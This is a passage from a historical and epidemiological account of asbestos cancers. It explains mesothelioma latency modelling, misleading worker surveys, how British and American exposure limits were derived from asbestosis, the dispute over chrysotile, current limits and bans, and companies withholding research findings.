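The rate is zero for the first ten years. The second cube is left out until t is greater than d + 10. Peto and colleagues suggested that a tumour may need a long time to grow large enough for doctors to detect, which would explain why so few deaths occur early on.

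The difference between two cubes comes from adding up the risks from each year of exposure. The risk from each year's dust begins ten years later and grows with the square of the time since that ten-year point. Early years therefore add much more risk than late ones. Forty years after someone starts a twenty-year job, the first year contributes about eight times as much risk as the last. The total keeps rising after the person leaves the job, because the time since each year of exposure keeps growing.

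EPA set K at 10⁻⁸, which also fits the Rochdale data. The values for the other three groups with suitable data were 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ for insulation workers, 3.2 × 10⁻⁸ for an amosite factory and 12 × 10⁻⁸ for a cement factory. Because these estimates vary twelvefold, the formula is a better guide to how risk changes over time than to its size in any one workplace. The formula may also fail at very long intervals. *Software for Apportionment of Asbestos-Related Mesotheliomas* cites a large study in which the rate of pleural mesothelioma levelled off after 40 to 45 years.

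### What a factory doctor would see

Suppose that 1,000 people start at a factory together and work there for twenty years in air containing 2 f/ml, and that K is 10⁻⁸. Twenty years after they start, only the first cubed term applies, so the rate is 10⁻⁸ × 2 × 10³, or 2 cases per 100,000 people a year. After forty years, it is 10⁻⁸ × 2 × (30³ − 10³), or 52 per 100,000.

| Years since starting | Cases per 100,000 people a year | Total cases expected so far among the 1,000 |
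|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 | 2 | 0.05 |
| 30 | 16 | 0.8 |
| 40 | 52 | 4 |
| 50 | 112 | 12 |

The totals don't account for deaths from other causes, so the real numbers would be somewhat lower. There is about a 95% chance that none of these workers has had mesothelioma by the day they leave.

In a real factory, people start in different years. Suppose a factory doctor looked after 1,000 employees whose time in the job ranged evenly from zero to twenty years, when they left. The formula predicts one case among them every 400 years. Among former employees, it predicts about six cases every ten years, counting only the first fifty years after each person started. Those patients would be seeing other doctors, who might not ask about a job they had left decades before. Raising the dust to 20 f/ml would cause ten times as many cases, but the factory doctor would still wait an average of forty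 years to see one. Asbestosis was far more visible, and Merewether and Price had found plenty of it among people still at work.

Mesothelioma was similarly slow to appear at the crocidolite mine at Wittenoom in Western Australia, even though exposure there was very dangerous. According to *Malignant mesotheliomas in former miners and millers of crocidolite at Wittenoom*, the first case came to light in 1960 and the second in 1969, so a review of the records in 1968 would have found only one. By the end of 2008 there had been 316 cases in men alone, and mesothelioma accounted for almost a tenth of the known deaths among the male workers.

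The average latency at Wittenoom was 35 years and the shortest was just under 13. *Malignant pleural mesothelioma in Italy* (Bianchi and Bianchi, 2009) reports an average of 48 years across 552 patients from a shipbuilding district, only one of whom fell ill within twenty years. These averages depend partly on when researchers stop counting. The Wittenoom average will rise as long as survivors continue to fall ill, because the mine closed in the 1960s and no recent recruits can add short latencies.

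### The argument from improved conditions

Gee and Greenberg use the term "latency lacuna" for the gap in evidence that the long delay creates. When a worker dies of the cancer, the exposure that caused it happened decades earlier. The factory has usually reduced its dust since then, so a manager can blame the death on old conditions and say that present ones are safe. By the time today's workers fall ill, conditions will have changed again, and managers can make the same claim.

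The argument is right that less asbestos in the air means a lower risk, and that past deaths overstate the danger to new recruits. But it is wrong to conclude that the risk has gone, or to treat the absence of cancer among recent recruits as evidence that it has. If the 1,000 workers in the example had started in 1932, when the British dust rules took effect, their doctor would have had to follow them all until about 1970 to have a 95% chance of seeing even one mesothelioma.

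Murray made an early version of the argument when he assured the inquiry of 1906, repeating what he had heard, that factories now took more care over dust. His claim concerned asbestosis, which could disable people within about ten years in the dustiest jobs, so a survey of workers in the 1910s could have tested it. The Home Secretary used the same reasoning in Parliament in 1934, when he attributed all the known deaths from asbestosis to conditions before the rules. It was then still decades too early to run a similar test for cancer.

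In the 1970s the argument turned to past dust levels. According to Tweedale, Turner Brothers objected to Julian Peto's estimate that average levels at Rochdale had never exceeded 15 f/ml after 1931. The company believed they had been much higher, with averages of up to 26 f/ml in some jobs even in 1972. A higher figure would have helped the company, because the same number of deaths at a higher exposure implies less risk from each fibre. Raising the estimate from 15 to 26 f/ml would cut the calculated risk at any given level by about 40%. Neither side could prove its case, because there were no reliable measurements from before the 1960s.

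The premise of steady improvement was not always true either. Peter Elmes, a chest physician whom Turner & Newall hired in 1983 to review its factories, told the firm in confidence that the Rochdale works was dirty and used outdated technology.

Experts also underestimated the harm asbestos would do across Britain. Doll believed in 1985 that mesothelioma would soon be under control. Julian Peto had thought a forecast of 50,000 British asbestos deaths over thirty years was too high, but in 1995 he published projections at least three or four times higher.

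Researchers can use the formula to estimate present risk without waiting forty years. If risk is proportional to concentration, they can take the deaths in an old group of workers, allow for how much dust those workers breathed, and calculate the risk at today's level. They need a group that has been followed for long enough and some idea of its past exposure, and few groups met both conditions before the 1970s. Gee and Greenberg argue that without good evidence it is wiser to assume that current exposure to a carcinogen is unsafe. They accept that this would sometimes lead to restrictions on a harmless substance, but think society would still gain overall.

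### The wartime survey of American shipyards

The United States Navy insulated its warships with asbestos, and wartime shipbuilding brought many new workers into the trade. In *A Health Survey of Pipe Covering Operations in Constructing Naval Vessels*, Fleischer, Viles and colleagues (1946) examined chest X-rays of 1,074 pipe coverers (the American term for laggers) at four shipyards and found asbestosis in three men. All three had worked with asbestos for more than twenty years. They concluded from this that pipe covering was "not a dangerous occupation".

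The three men's long service should have been a warning. Lemen and Landrigan (2017) point out in *Toward an Asbestos Ban in the United States* that the great majority of workers had less than five years of exposure, so the survey was unlikely to detect a disease that takes longer to appear. Among the longest-serving men at the two yards where the cases occurred, 3 of 26 (12%) had asbestosis, compared with 0.3% of everyone X-rayed. At another yard, the survey covered only 48 of 551 pipe coverers. The 48 were older men who worked in the shop, although most of the insulating took place aboard the ships.

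Fleischer and colleagues had noticed that the rate of disease was oddly low for such dusty work. They regarded fewer than 5 million dust particles per cubic foot as good control, but the average on board ship ranged from 11 million at one yard to 142 million at another. Most of these particles were not asbestos. They attributed the low rate to the variety of the work, since men moved between dusty and cleaner jobs and also handled insulation without asbestos. This was reasonable, but the men's short service explained the result at least as well. They did recommend exhaust ventilation for the dustiest tasks, including installation on board.

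The survey could not have shown that pipe covering did not cause cancer, even if that had been its purpose. The Navy began using amosite felt on turbines in 1934 and amosite pipe covering in 1937. When the paper went to the journal in September 1945, workers had been fitting the new pipe covering on Navy ships for at most about eight years. The formula gives a mesothelioma rate of zero over such a short period, however much dust the men breathed.

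Philip Drinker, a co-author of the paper, advised the US Maritime Commission on health. Lemen and Landrigan quote his view that in wartime "often we must condone practices that we would not accept in peacetime". This view may have made a reassuring result easier to accept, but the paper's reasoning was unsound regardless of the war.

Later studies of the same trade found much more disease. *Asbestos Exposure During Naval Vessel Overhaul* (Marr, 1964) reported that the insulation shop at Long Beach Naval Shipyard, which employed 50 to 80 people, had already retired five men with asbestosis after an average of 15 years' exposure. Marr warned that X-rays were not an adequate means of control, because cases usually took at least seven years to develop. In the same year, Selikoff found asbestosis in most long-serving insulators. The earlier shipyard survey had found so little disease mainly because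 it was done too soon.

### Rochdale after the dust rules

The Rochdale study that Knox and his colleagues presented in New York in 1964 and published the following year had a better design. It used the same method as Doll's 1955 paper, and Doll had worked on the new study too. Tweedale reports that the paper suggested the hazards to life might have been completely eliminated, but added that nobody could yet say so with confidence and that further observation was needed. Turner Brothers preferred to stress the suggestion that the hazards might have been eliminated.

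The caution was necessary because only 198 men had worked at the factory for twenty years or more by 1961, and the researchers had not traced everyone. Even if all 198 had started in 1933 and breathed 10 f/ml ever since, the formula would predict only about 0.5 mesotheliomas among them by 1961, so the most likely number of cases was zero. The study had a better chance of detecting lung cancer, which appears sooner. Even so, Selikoff thought that researchers should follow such men for at least thirty years, and nobody who started after the rules came in had reached that point. In 1971 Hilton Lewinsohn, a Turner & Newall doctor, told Selikoff about several mesotheliomas at Rochdale that the published studies had left out, though he still expected Selikoff to be wrong.

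Doll resumed the work in 1972, and Peto later joined him. They soon found more lung cancer and other respiratory disease than expected among people exposed only after 1933. It had therefore taken about forty years to establish that the dust rules had not removed the hazard. In 1980, Peto also reported seven pleural mesotheliomas at the factory. Peto and colleagues calculated that, at the rate these deaths implied, about 10% of men who started at age 20 would die of mesothelioma before age 80. This figure is imprecise because it is based on only seven deaths.

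Another death at the factory shows that the danger lasted well beyond the 1930s. Donald Robinson, a foreman at Turner Brothers, died of mesothelioma in 1984, aged 41. He was born more than ten years after the 1931 rules and is unlikely to have started work before the late 1950s.

Dust levels fell after 1931, so later recruits probably faced a lower risk than earlier workers. How much lower is harder to say, because a simple comparison of deaths would exaggerate the improvement. In 1972, a man hired in 1925 was 47 years past his first exposure, while a man hired in 1935 was only 37 years past his. If both had worked for twenty years in equally dusty air, the formula gives the earlier recruit more than twice the rate of mesothelioma. The later recruits would therefore have looked healthier even if the rules had achieved nothing. To measure the effect of the rules, researchers have to compare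 the two groups at the same number of years after first exposure.

### Workers who died too soon to get cancer

People who died of asbestosis or tuberculosis in their thirties could not develop a cancer in their sixties, so asbestosis could hide mesothelioma by killing the most heavily exposed workers first. Murray's patient said that his nine workmates had died at around 30. The formula gives a very low rate of mesothelioma so soon after first exposure, even in heavy dust.

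The older a worker is when first exposed to asbestos, the more likely he is to die of something else before mesothelioma appears. Peto and colleagues estimated that an insulator who started at 20 had a 15% chance of dying of mesothelioma before 80. The chance was 7% for a man who started at 30, 3% at 40, and less than 1% at 50. The older men were just as susceptible, but they had fewer years left in which the cancer could appear.

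A rough calculation suggests that early deaths from asbestosis prevented few mesotheliomas in Britain. Suppose the 148 people officially recorded as dying of asbestosis between 1931 and 1940 had each breathed 20 f/ml for ten years, and had instead lived until fifty years after first exposure. The formula then predicts about a dozen mesotheliomas among them, more than half appearing over forty years after first exposure. The true number could be several times higher, because death certificates missed many cases of asbestosis and some of the workers had breathed crocidolite. Even so, the cases would have been spread over several decades and many hospitals.

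Tuberculosis killed far more people, but its effect on the number of mesotheliomas is harder to estimate because it also hid the cancers that did occur. But deaths from other causes cannot explain most of the delay. The estimate of 15% for young insulators already allowed for a death rate from other causes 26% above the national level, and many of them still lived long enough to get mesothelioma.

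### The healthy old workers

The workers who survived also gave a misleading impression of safety. Lucy Deane warned in 1898 that every unhealthy industry has some old workers who seem to thrive on it. She called them "the survivors of their mates". She wanted to compare death rates instead, but the inspectors had neither time nor opportunity to collect them.

People went on citing such survivors for most of the next century. Knox visited the Canadian asbestos mines in 1952 and reported being assured that many men over 70 still worked there and were "active and vigorous". When Gee visited British asbestos plants in the 1980s as a union safety adviser, workers told him about the pensioners who came to the annual party after twenty or thirty years in the factory. Gee and Greenberg call this the "pensioners' party fallacy", because the people who had died of asbestos disease were not at the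 party.

Mesothelioma makes it especially easy to mistake healthy pensioners for evidence that a workplace was safe. Even if 15% of a workforce eventually die of the disease, there will still be plenty of healthy pensioners. It also kills so quickly that a man could attend one pensioners' party in good health and die before the next. Pensioners who are still healthy remain at risk. In the worked example, the rate of mesothelioma more than doubles between forty and fifty years after exposure begins.

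### What time hid and what asbestosis hid

The delay alone would have kept mesothelioma rare until at least the 1950s among people who started work after the 1931 rules, whatever doctors were looking for. The delay also explains most of the failure of the American shipyard survey, because in 1945 even a search for cancer would have found almost nothing among wartime recruits. The survey's method, a chest X-ray of mostly current employees, suited asbestosis and would also have missed cancers in people who had left.

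By the 1950s severe asbestosis seemed rarer in the factories, but any effect of the new dust rules on cancer would take much longer to appear. People who judged the safety of asbestos by asbestosis therefore saw an improvement long before there was any evidence about cancer in people who had worked only under the new conditions. If asbestos had caused only cancer, the delay would have been just as long, but there would have been no dust rules or decline in asbestosis to cite as progress.

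The focus on asbestosis also led doctors to discount cancers that had already appeared, as Cartier did with his two Canadian patients. Insulators had worked with asbestos for decades before the war, but researchers studied factories instead. When Selikoff and his colleagues examined the deaths of 632 American insulators, they found 45 from lung cancer, where they expected 6.6, and four from mesothelioma, according to Lemen and Landrigan. The excess of lung cancer became statistically clear only after 25 years of follow-up, so a much earlier study might have missed it. A study of the longest-serving insulators in the early 1950s might have led to the discovery up to ten years earlier, but the rest of the delay was due to the long time the disease takes to develop.

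## Exposure limits set for asbestosis and the cancers they allowed

By the 1950s people commonly judged the safety of asbestos by whether workers were getting asbestosis. An American exposure limit proposed in 1938 and a British one published in 1968 were also meant to prevent that disease. The British limit appeared eight years after Wagner and his colleagues had linked asbestos to mesothelioma, but its calculation did not account for cancer. By later estimates, it would have allowed about one death from mesothelioma for every 25 people who spent a working life exposed to amosite at that level. It was also too high to prevent asbestosis.

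### How to derive a limit

The calculation has four steps:

1. Choose an endpoint, the harm that the limit should prevent.
2. Measure how much dust a group of workers breathed, and count how many of them have the endpoint.
3. Decide what rate of disease is acceptable.
4. Find the concentration at which workers would reach that rate by the end of a working life.

If 1% of workers have early asbestosis after a cumulative exposure of 100 f/ml-years, and 1% is acceptable, then spreading that exposure over a 50-year working life gives a limit of 2 f/ml.

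According to Corn and Corn (1995), in *Changing Approaches to Assessment of Environmental Inhalation Risk*, American hygienists assumed that less exposure means less injury and that the risk becomes negligible below some level. The second assumption suits many poisons, but scientists generally do not make it for substances that cause cancer.

The third step, choosing an acceptable rate, is a value judgement that measurements cannot settle. In 1979 Julian Peto told Turner Brothers that he had always thought risks of about 1% or 2% "quite acceptable". Tweedale notes that Peto presented this as a personal view, and that trade unions objected to experts deciding what risks workers should bear. The first step is the important one for mesothelioma, because the later steps cannot allow for a disease that nobody counts in step two.

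### The American limit of 1938

In 1938 the US Public Health Service published a study by Dreessen and colleagues of 541 employees at three textile plants that used chrysotile. The investigators drew air through liquid to trap the dust, counted the particles under a microscope and estimated each worker's exposure. They found well-established asbestosis only where the air held more than 5 million particles per cubic foot. The three cases below that level were all doubtful. They proposed 5 million "tentatively" as the threshold until better data were available.

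The workers had not been exposed for long enough for the survey to support even a tentative limit. Corn and Corn quote a 1971 review by the American Conference of Governmental Industrial Hygienists, a professional body that publishes recommended limits. Of the 105 workers exposed to less than 5 million particles, 82 had worked for under five years and only four for more than ten. Even if half of all long-serving workers developed asbestosis at that level, there would be a 1 in 16 chance that all four were healthy. In the next band, between 5 and 10 million particles, 7 of 36 workers already had the disease. The survey also examined workers at a single point in time, so it missed many who had fallen ill or died.

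A 1935 study should have encouraged caution. It found X-ray changes in 87% of American asbestos textile workers with more than fifteen years in the industry, according to Lemen and Landrigan. Its authors thought it was too early to set any standard for asbestos dust.

The instrument was also poorly suited to asbestos because it counted every particle, and most were not fibres. Corn and Corn give the 1938 limit as roughly equivalent to 30 f/ml, fifteen times the later British figure.

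Officials adopted the number even though the only long-term evidence that dust below this level was safe came from four textile workers. By 1942 seven states had made the limit a legal standard, and South Carolina allowed three times as much dust. The hygienists' conference adopted the limit in 1946. In Britain, the Factory Inspectorate published the American limit as general guidance before 1969, according to a minister's answer of 20 October 1982 in Hansard (1982), the official record of Parliament.

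In 1962 the conference wrote that its limit "relates to the prevention of asbestosis", although Doll had published his lung cancer study seven years earlier. At its 1956 meeting, one of its members, Herbert Stokinger of the Public Health Service, had called the limits only "educated guesses" and proposed making them 100 to 500 times stricter for substances that cause cancer. That would have cut the asbestos limit from 30 f/ml to between 0.06 and 0.3 f/ml, close to today's limits. The conference could have done this without knowing about mesothelioma, as long as it accepted that asbestos caused lung cancer. But Stokinger changed his position, according to Lemen and Landrigan. He led the committee on limits from 1962, and it kept the old figure until 1968, when it proposed 2 million particles, or about 12 f/ml.

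### The British limit of 1968

The British Occupational Hygiene Society used better measurements, which counted fibres separately from other dust. It studied 290 men who had worked at Turner Brothers' Rochdale factory for at least ten years since 1933. It looked for an early sign of asbestosis, crackling sounds at the base of the lungs when a man breathes in. It estimated that no more than about 1% of men would have this sign after 100 f/ml-years, and so arrived at a limit of 2 f/ml over 50 years.

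None of the men could have had 50 years of exposure under the conditions the society was studying. Cancer Research UK's *The link between working with asbestos and mesothelioma* (2014) dates the study to 1966, when someone hired in 1933 had worked for at most 33 years. The society therefore had to extrapolate well beyond the period it had observed, for a disease that keeps getting worse with time. It also relied on men still employed at the factory, as Dreessen and Merewether had.

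Peto criticised the standard in evidence to a government inquiry, the Advisory Committee on Asbestos, and in a paper in *The Lancet* in 1978. Gee and Greenberg report his estimate that one worker in ten would get asbestosis at the permitted level, ten times the rate the society had intended to allow. He also pointed to lung cancer among men exposed only after 1933, and to mesothelioma at a factory that used mainly chrysotile. In a private letter he called the standard "wildly wrong", and he later regretted making his published criticism "far too obliquely".

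Berry and colleagues, who also re-examined the Rochdale workforce, reached a similar conclusion about asbestosis. They estimated in 1979 that keeping possible asbestosis to 1% after 40 years would require an average concentration between 0.3 and 1.1 f/ml. The 2 f/ml limit was therefore too high even for asbestosis, the disease it was meant to control, so basing it on asbestosis rather than cancer was only part of the problem. A limit that prevented asbestosis would have been at least two or three times lower on most of these estimates, and would also have prevented some of the cancers.

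Cancer Research UK describes Peto's 1978 paper as a game changer for asbestos legislation, but Britain kept the 2 f/ml limit for chrysotile until January 1983.

### How far the 1969 rules took cancer into account

The government used the new knowledge about mesothelioma in other parts of its rules. The Asbestos Regulations 1969 extended protection to industries that used asbestos as well as those that manufactured it. The guidance issued with them set a limit of 0.2 f/ml for crocidolite, a tenth of the limit for the other types of asbestos.

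Gadian (1968), a medical officer for two chemical firms in the Manchester area, wrote *Asbestos: A New Hazard* while officials were drafting these rules. He described mesothelioma as a third hazard that could follow slight exposure in laggers, their families and people living near factories, and gave this as the reason for extending the rules. He thought the American particle limit should come down much further. But he described asbestosis and lung cancer as "now firmly under control", and expected that good management could limit mesothelioma just as effectively.

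Hilton Lewinsohn, the Turner & Newall doctor, made the same argument in the discussion of Gadian's paper. He presented figures for 489 men first exposed after 1933, each with more than ten years' exposure. Six had died of cancer of the lung or pleura, against 5.78 expected. He hoped that if the industry could control asbestosis and lung cancer, mesothelioma "would present no greater difficulty". His remark is direct evidence that apparent success against the known diseases produced confidence about the new one. Lewinsohn had an interest in reassuring his audience, but Gadian did not work for an asbestos manufacturer and had just set out in detail the evidence that slight exposure could be harmful.

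Doll chaired official enquiries into asbestos in 1968 and 1971, which concluded that "no amount of exposure is completely free from risk". Government advisers received this opinion, but according to Tweedale, the reports were not published until 1975.

Death certificates also show that asbestosis, the disease used to set the limit, was only a small part of the problem. A second parliamentary answer, given on 28 October (Hansard, 1982), lists 78 certificates from 1969 that mentioned asbestosis and 159 that mentioned mesothelioma, including 27 that mentioned both. Of these 210 people, only 27 had asbestosis without lung cancer or mesothelioma. The deaths resulted from exposures in earlier decades, and doctors overlooked some cases of asbestosis. Even so, most of these deaths already involved one of the two cancers in the year the government adopted a limit derived from asbestosis.

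The stricter limit for crocidolite was a response to mesothelioma, but nobody had the measurements to calculate how strict it should be. According to Tweedale and McCulloch, in *Chrysophiles versus Chrysophobes*, the limit made crocidolite uneconomic to use, and the British industry had stopped importing it by 1969. Gadian thought there was no reliable evidence that amosite alone caused cancer, and British firms kept using amosite through most of the 1970s at the same limit as chrysotile. The known danger of crocidolite may have helped to hide the danger of amosite. The two were also hard to separate because the only mine that produced amosite invariably mixed it with crocidolite.

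Inspectors enforced the new rules more actively than the old ones. They obtained 299 convictions between 1971 and 1981, compared with two prosecutions in the previous 37 years, but the average fine was below £250 every year.

### What 2 f/ml meant for mesothelioma

John Hodgson and Andrew Darnton, of HSE, made the standard British estimates of cancer risk by fibre type in *The quantitative risks of mesothelioma and lung cancer in relation to asbestos exposure* (2000). They collected studies of exposed workers, divided the number of mesotheliomas in each group by its average cumulative exposure, and adjusted for the group's size and age. They estimated that, for the same exposure, the mesothelioma risks from chrysotile, amosite and crocidolite were in a ratio of roughly 1 to 100 to 500. Darnton updated the analysis in 2023 with longer follow-up and more groups, and the three fibres stayed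 in the same order.

The table applies their estimates for cumulative exposures between 10 and 100 f/ml-years to a worker who breathes 2 f/ml for 50 years.

| Fibre | Mesothelioma deaths per 100,000 people for each f/ml-year | Simple multiplication by 100 | Adjusted for exposure spread over 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crocidolite | 400 | 40% | About 24% |
| Amosite | 65 | 6.5% | About 4% |
| Chrysotile | 2 | 0.2% | About 0.1% |

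The same exposure was supposed to cause early asbestosis in 1% of workers, but Peto estimated that it would cause the disease in 10%. Asbestosis was therefore the much more common outcome for chrysotile, but for amosite the limit allowed several times as many deaths from mesothelioma as the cases of early asbestosis it was meant to allow.

The last column is adjusted because Hodgson and Darnton's figures are for a few years of exposure starting at about age 30. Someone who works from 20 to 70 inhales much of the dust late in life, when it adds less risk. Under the EPA formula for mesothelioma, which accounts for timing, the risk by age 80 is about 1.7 times as high when the same total exposure falls between ages 30 and 35 as when it is spread over ages 20 to 70.

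Simple multiplication becomes even less reliable at higher doses. At 250 f/ml-years of crocidolite, it implies that every worker would develop mesothelioma, although many would first die of asbestosis, lung cancer or an unrelated cause. Hodgson and Darnton also found that pleural mesothelioma rose less than proportionally with exposure, so each additional fibre added less risk in heavily exposed groups. Mesothelioma of the abdominal lining rose more than proportionally.

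Estimates for chrysotile also depend heavily on the workplaces studied. With the potency that fits the Rochdale factory, the EPA formula gives a risk of about 3% for 2 f/ml over 50 years, more than twenty times the figure in the table. Part of the difference may come from crocidolite, which Turner Brothers eventually acknowledged using in small quantities until the 1960s. The amosite estimates are closer together, at about 4% from Hodgson and Darnton and 10% from the formula.

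The separate crocidolite limit reduced the risk from that fibre, but the same method still gives a mesothelioma risk of about 2% for 50 years of exposure at 0.2 f/ml. The British rules of 1969 allowed a higher risk of mesothelioma from amosite at its own limit, although they treated amosite as less dangerous than crocidolite.

The limit also offered poor protection against lung cancer. A worker exposed to 2 f/ml reaches 25 f/ml-years, the Helsinki standard for attributing a lung cancer to asbestos, after 12.5 years.

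### Whether any exposure is safe

The Advisory Committee on Asbestos looked for a threshold, a dose below which asbestos does no harm, and concluded in 1979 that the available studies showed none. Most regulators assume that risk is proportional to exposure, so any exposure carries some risk.

Those who believe in a threshold argue that this assumption exaggerates the harm from small exposures. The lungs clear many inhaled fibres, and cells can repair some of the damage. If disease begins only when fibres accumulate faster than the body can deal with them, extrapolating in a straight line from data on heavily exposed workers would predict deaths at low exposure that never happen. The argument is more plausible for chrysotile, which clears relatively quickly, than for the two amphiboles.

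Some predictions of asbestos deaths have been wrong. IERF (2026), in a submission to the US Environmental Protection Agency, criticises a 1970s forecast by American government scientists that past exposure would cause two million cancer deaths in thirty years, or about 67,000 a year. Lemen and Landrigan, who support a ban, put the actual toll at 12,000 to 15,000 a year, so the forecast was several times too high. But a forecast can fail because it overestimates how many people were heavily exposed, so its failure is weak evidence about the effects of the lowest doses.

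Studies of workers are unlikely to settle whether mesothelioma risk has a threshold. Hodgson and Darnton estimated 2 deaths per 100,000 people exposed to 1 f/ml-year of chrysotile, so researchers would have to follow about 50,000 people with that exposure to expect one additional mesothelioma. They could not distinguish that case from the few that occur without any known exposure. A study that found no additional cases would be consistent with both a threshold and a risk proportional to exposure.

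Limits therefore have to rest on an assumption about low doses. Stating the assumption at least lets people see how much risk a limit allows. The 1979 committee estimated that 50 years at 1 f/ml would cause between 0.25% and 2.25% of workers to die early, though it expected real exposures to average less than the limit. The government had this estimate when it adopted 1 f/ml for chrysotile in 1983.

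### The dispute over chrysotile

If chrysotile causes little or no mesothelioma, a country might ban the other fibres and keep using it. Chrysotile accounted for more than 90% of the asbestos used in the twentieth century and makes up all the asbestos still traded. Tweedale and McCulloch describe two conferences, at Harvard in 1988 and in New York in 1990, whose participants refused to attend each other's meetings. Speakers at Harvard said chrysotile did not cause mesothelioma and was safe with proper precautions, while those in New York said it caused both mesothelioma and lung cancer.

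*Written evidence from Prof Julian Peto FMedSci FRS (ASB0036)*, submitted to a parliamentary committee, reports that chrysotile made up 88% of British asbestos imports from 1955 to 1990 but only 2% of the asbestos fibres in the lungs of recent patients with mesothelioma or lung cancer. Amphibole fibres remain measurable 60 years after exposure. Peto concludes that chrysotile carries a much lower risk of mesothelioma than amphiboles, probably because the lungs eliminate it rapidly. His figures cannot rule out harm that chrysotile did before it was eliminated.

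Quebec's miners are a more direct test because they worked with chrysotile alone. McDonald (1997) followed about 11,000 men born between 1891 and 1920, most of them miners and mill workers. Of the 8,009 known to have died, 38 (about 0.5%) had probably died of mesothelioma. The rate was 33.7 per 100,000 a year at Thetford Mines and 13.2 in the town of Asbestos. Many researchers attribute the difference to tremolite, an amphibole that contaminates some chrysotile deposits and was more common at Thetford. If they are right, pure chrysotile causes even fewer mesotheliomas than the Quebec totals suggest. The asbestos industry funded much of this research, but the study reported cases that were against the industry's interests.

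Critics reply that workers who breathe commercial chrysotile also breathe its contaminants. Lemen (2004) argues that chrysotile meets all nine of Austin Bradford Hill's tests for judging whether an association is causal. Many American insulators developed mesothelioma after working with products made mostly from chrysotile, and Selikoff believed that the United States had imported only trivial amounts of amphibole before the 1940s. But the Navy began using insulation made of amosite, an amphibole, in the 1930s, so this evidence is less clear than it appeared.

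Unlike the human studies, animal experiments had not shown crocidolite to be more carcinogenic than chrysotile, according to the research review *Biological effects of mineral fibres*. The review suggests that chrysotile may do less harm in people because it does not last in the lungs for the 10 to 20 years that a human tumour takes to develop. How long the fibres last would matter much less in laboratory rats, which live for only two or three years.

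The human evidence as a whole supports a large difference in risk between the fibres, but it does not support the claim that chrysotile is harmless. Chrysotile also should not be judged by mesothelioma alone, because it causes far more lung cancers than mesotheliomas. A government that considered only mesothelioma would overlook those lung cancers, much as the people who set earlier limits overlooked cancer by considering only asbestosis.

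### Limits and bans in 2026

Cancer gradually replaced asbestosis as the main reason for lowering the limits. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) set its first asbestos limit at 12 f/ml in May 1971 and cut it to 5 f/ml that December. Corn and Corn explain that these limits were meant primarily to prevent asbestosis and gave only limited protection against cancer. OSHA lowered the limit to 2 f/ml in 1976 and to 0.2 f/ml in 1986. Before the 1986 reduction, it had estimated that 45 years of exposure would cause 64 cancer deaths per 1,000 workers at 2 f/ml and 6.7 at 0.2 f/ml.

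OSHA chose 0.2 f/ml because it considered this the lowest feasible level, even though the remaining risk was substantial. Greenberg (2004), in *The British approach to asbestos standard setting*, argues that each new British standard similarly matched what factories could achieve at a reasonable cost. If so, basing the 1968 limit on cancer might not have made it much lower, but it would have obliged the hygiene society to say how many deaths it was prepared to accept.

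| | Workplace limit | Main endpoint and what holds the limit up | Ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | 0.01 f/ml averaged over 8 hours | Lung cancer and mesothelioma; what employers can measure and achieve | All types, since 2005 |
| Britain | 0.1 f/ml averaged over 4 hours | Cancer; practicability and measurement | All types, since 1999 |
| United States | 0.1 f/ml averaged over 8 hours | Cancer; the lowest feasible level | Several remaining uses of chrysotile, under the 2024 rule |

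The EU set the newest limit in 2023, when a directive cut it from 0.1 to 0.01 f/ml and gave member states until 21 December 2025 to comply. By December 2029 they must also switch to electron microscopes, which can detect fibres too thin for the optical microscopes that most laboratories use. The American limit of 0.1 f/ml dates from 1994, when OSHA calculated that 45 years of exposure at that level would still cause 3.4 cancer deaths per 1,000 workers.

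The British and American limits are both 0.1 f/ml, but the British limit is averaged over four hours and the American over eight, which makes the British limit stricter for short jobs. Someone who breathes 0.2 f/ml for four hours and clean air for the next four has an eight-hour average of 0.1 f/ml, which meets the American limit, but their average over the first four hours is twice the British limit.

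HSE considered whether to follow the EU. In June it concluded that there was no clear evidence that a lower limit would reduce exposure or improve health, according to Gordons LLP's *HSE publishes asbestos control limit review* (2026). HSE also said that such low concentrations are difficult to measure. Its argument is about the practical effect of changing the limit and does not depend on 0.1 f/ml being safe. On Hodgson and Darnton's figures, breathing amosite at that level for 50 years would cause about 2 or 3 mesotheliomas per 1,000 people. Few workers would be exposed for that long, and employers must also reduce exposure as far as reasonably practicable and provide respirators where necessary.

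These limits now mainly protect people who remove asbestos or who repair or demolish buildings and equipment that contain it. The bans prevent new uses but leave old insulation and boards in place, including the amosite that Britain was still installing in the 1970s.

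## Whether the cancer risk was unknown or concealed

Asbestos companies paid for research that linked asbestos to cancer and kept some of it private. Doctors and inspectors who worried only about asbestosis may therefore have lacked evidence that company lawyers had in their files. How much of the delay this explains depends on the cancer and the date. Doctors openly suspected a link with lung cancer from the 1930s, and companies withheld evidence that would have strengthened the suspicion. The companies seem to have known very little about mesothelioma before 1960, after which anyone could read about it in the medical journals.

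| Date | Episode | Disease concerned |
|---|---|---|
| 1943–51 | Companies keep tumours in mice out of print | Lung cancer |
| 1944 to about 1950 | A lawyer for Quebec's mines supplies a private file of 11 cancers | Lung cancer (9), mesothelioma (2) |
| 1951–54 | A second mouse study goes unpublished | Lung cancer |
| 1955 | Turner Brothers tries to stop Doll's paper | Lung cancer |
| 1962 | A report on the South African asbestos district stays confidential | Asbestosis, mesothelioma |
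| 1970s | Trade associations defend chrysotile | Mainly mesothelioma |

### The Saranac mice

The Saranac Laboratory in New York State tested the effects of industrial dusts on animals, often for the companies that produced them. The notes to the podcast *Asbestos: A Conspiracy 4,500 Years in the Making* describe a contract that nine asbestos companies signed with the laboratory in November 1936. The companies would own the results, and the laboratory could publish them only "if deemed desirable".

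Leroy Gardner, the director, was the leading American authority on dust diseases in animals. In one experiment, mice breathed long chrysotile fibres for up to two years. *Chronology of Asbestos Cancer Discoveries* (Schepers, 1995) reproduces his handwritten notes on 11 of the mice. Gardner judged that nine had tumours, about six times the usual rate for that strain in his laboratory, and he reported this to the manufacturer Johns Manville in 1943. The mice did not have asbestosis, so their tumours were evidence against the scarring theory of lung cancer.

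Philip Enterline, an American epidemiologist, argued in 1993 that Gardner had seen only adenomas, benign growths that mice often develop anyway. Schepers, who ran the laboratory in the 1950s, replied that most of the tumours were malignant. Gardner's notes do not fully support either view. One mouse had a large lung cancer that had spread to the liver and spleen, and another had tumours throughout its abdomen. Gardner suspected cancer in a third and was unsure whether a fourth had a tumour at all. He described the growths in the other five as adenomas or something similar. The strain was prone to tumours, and he had kept no unexposed mice for comparison.

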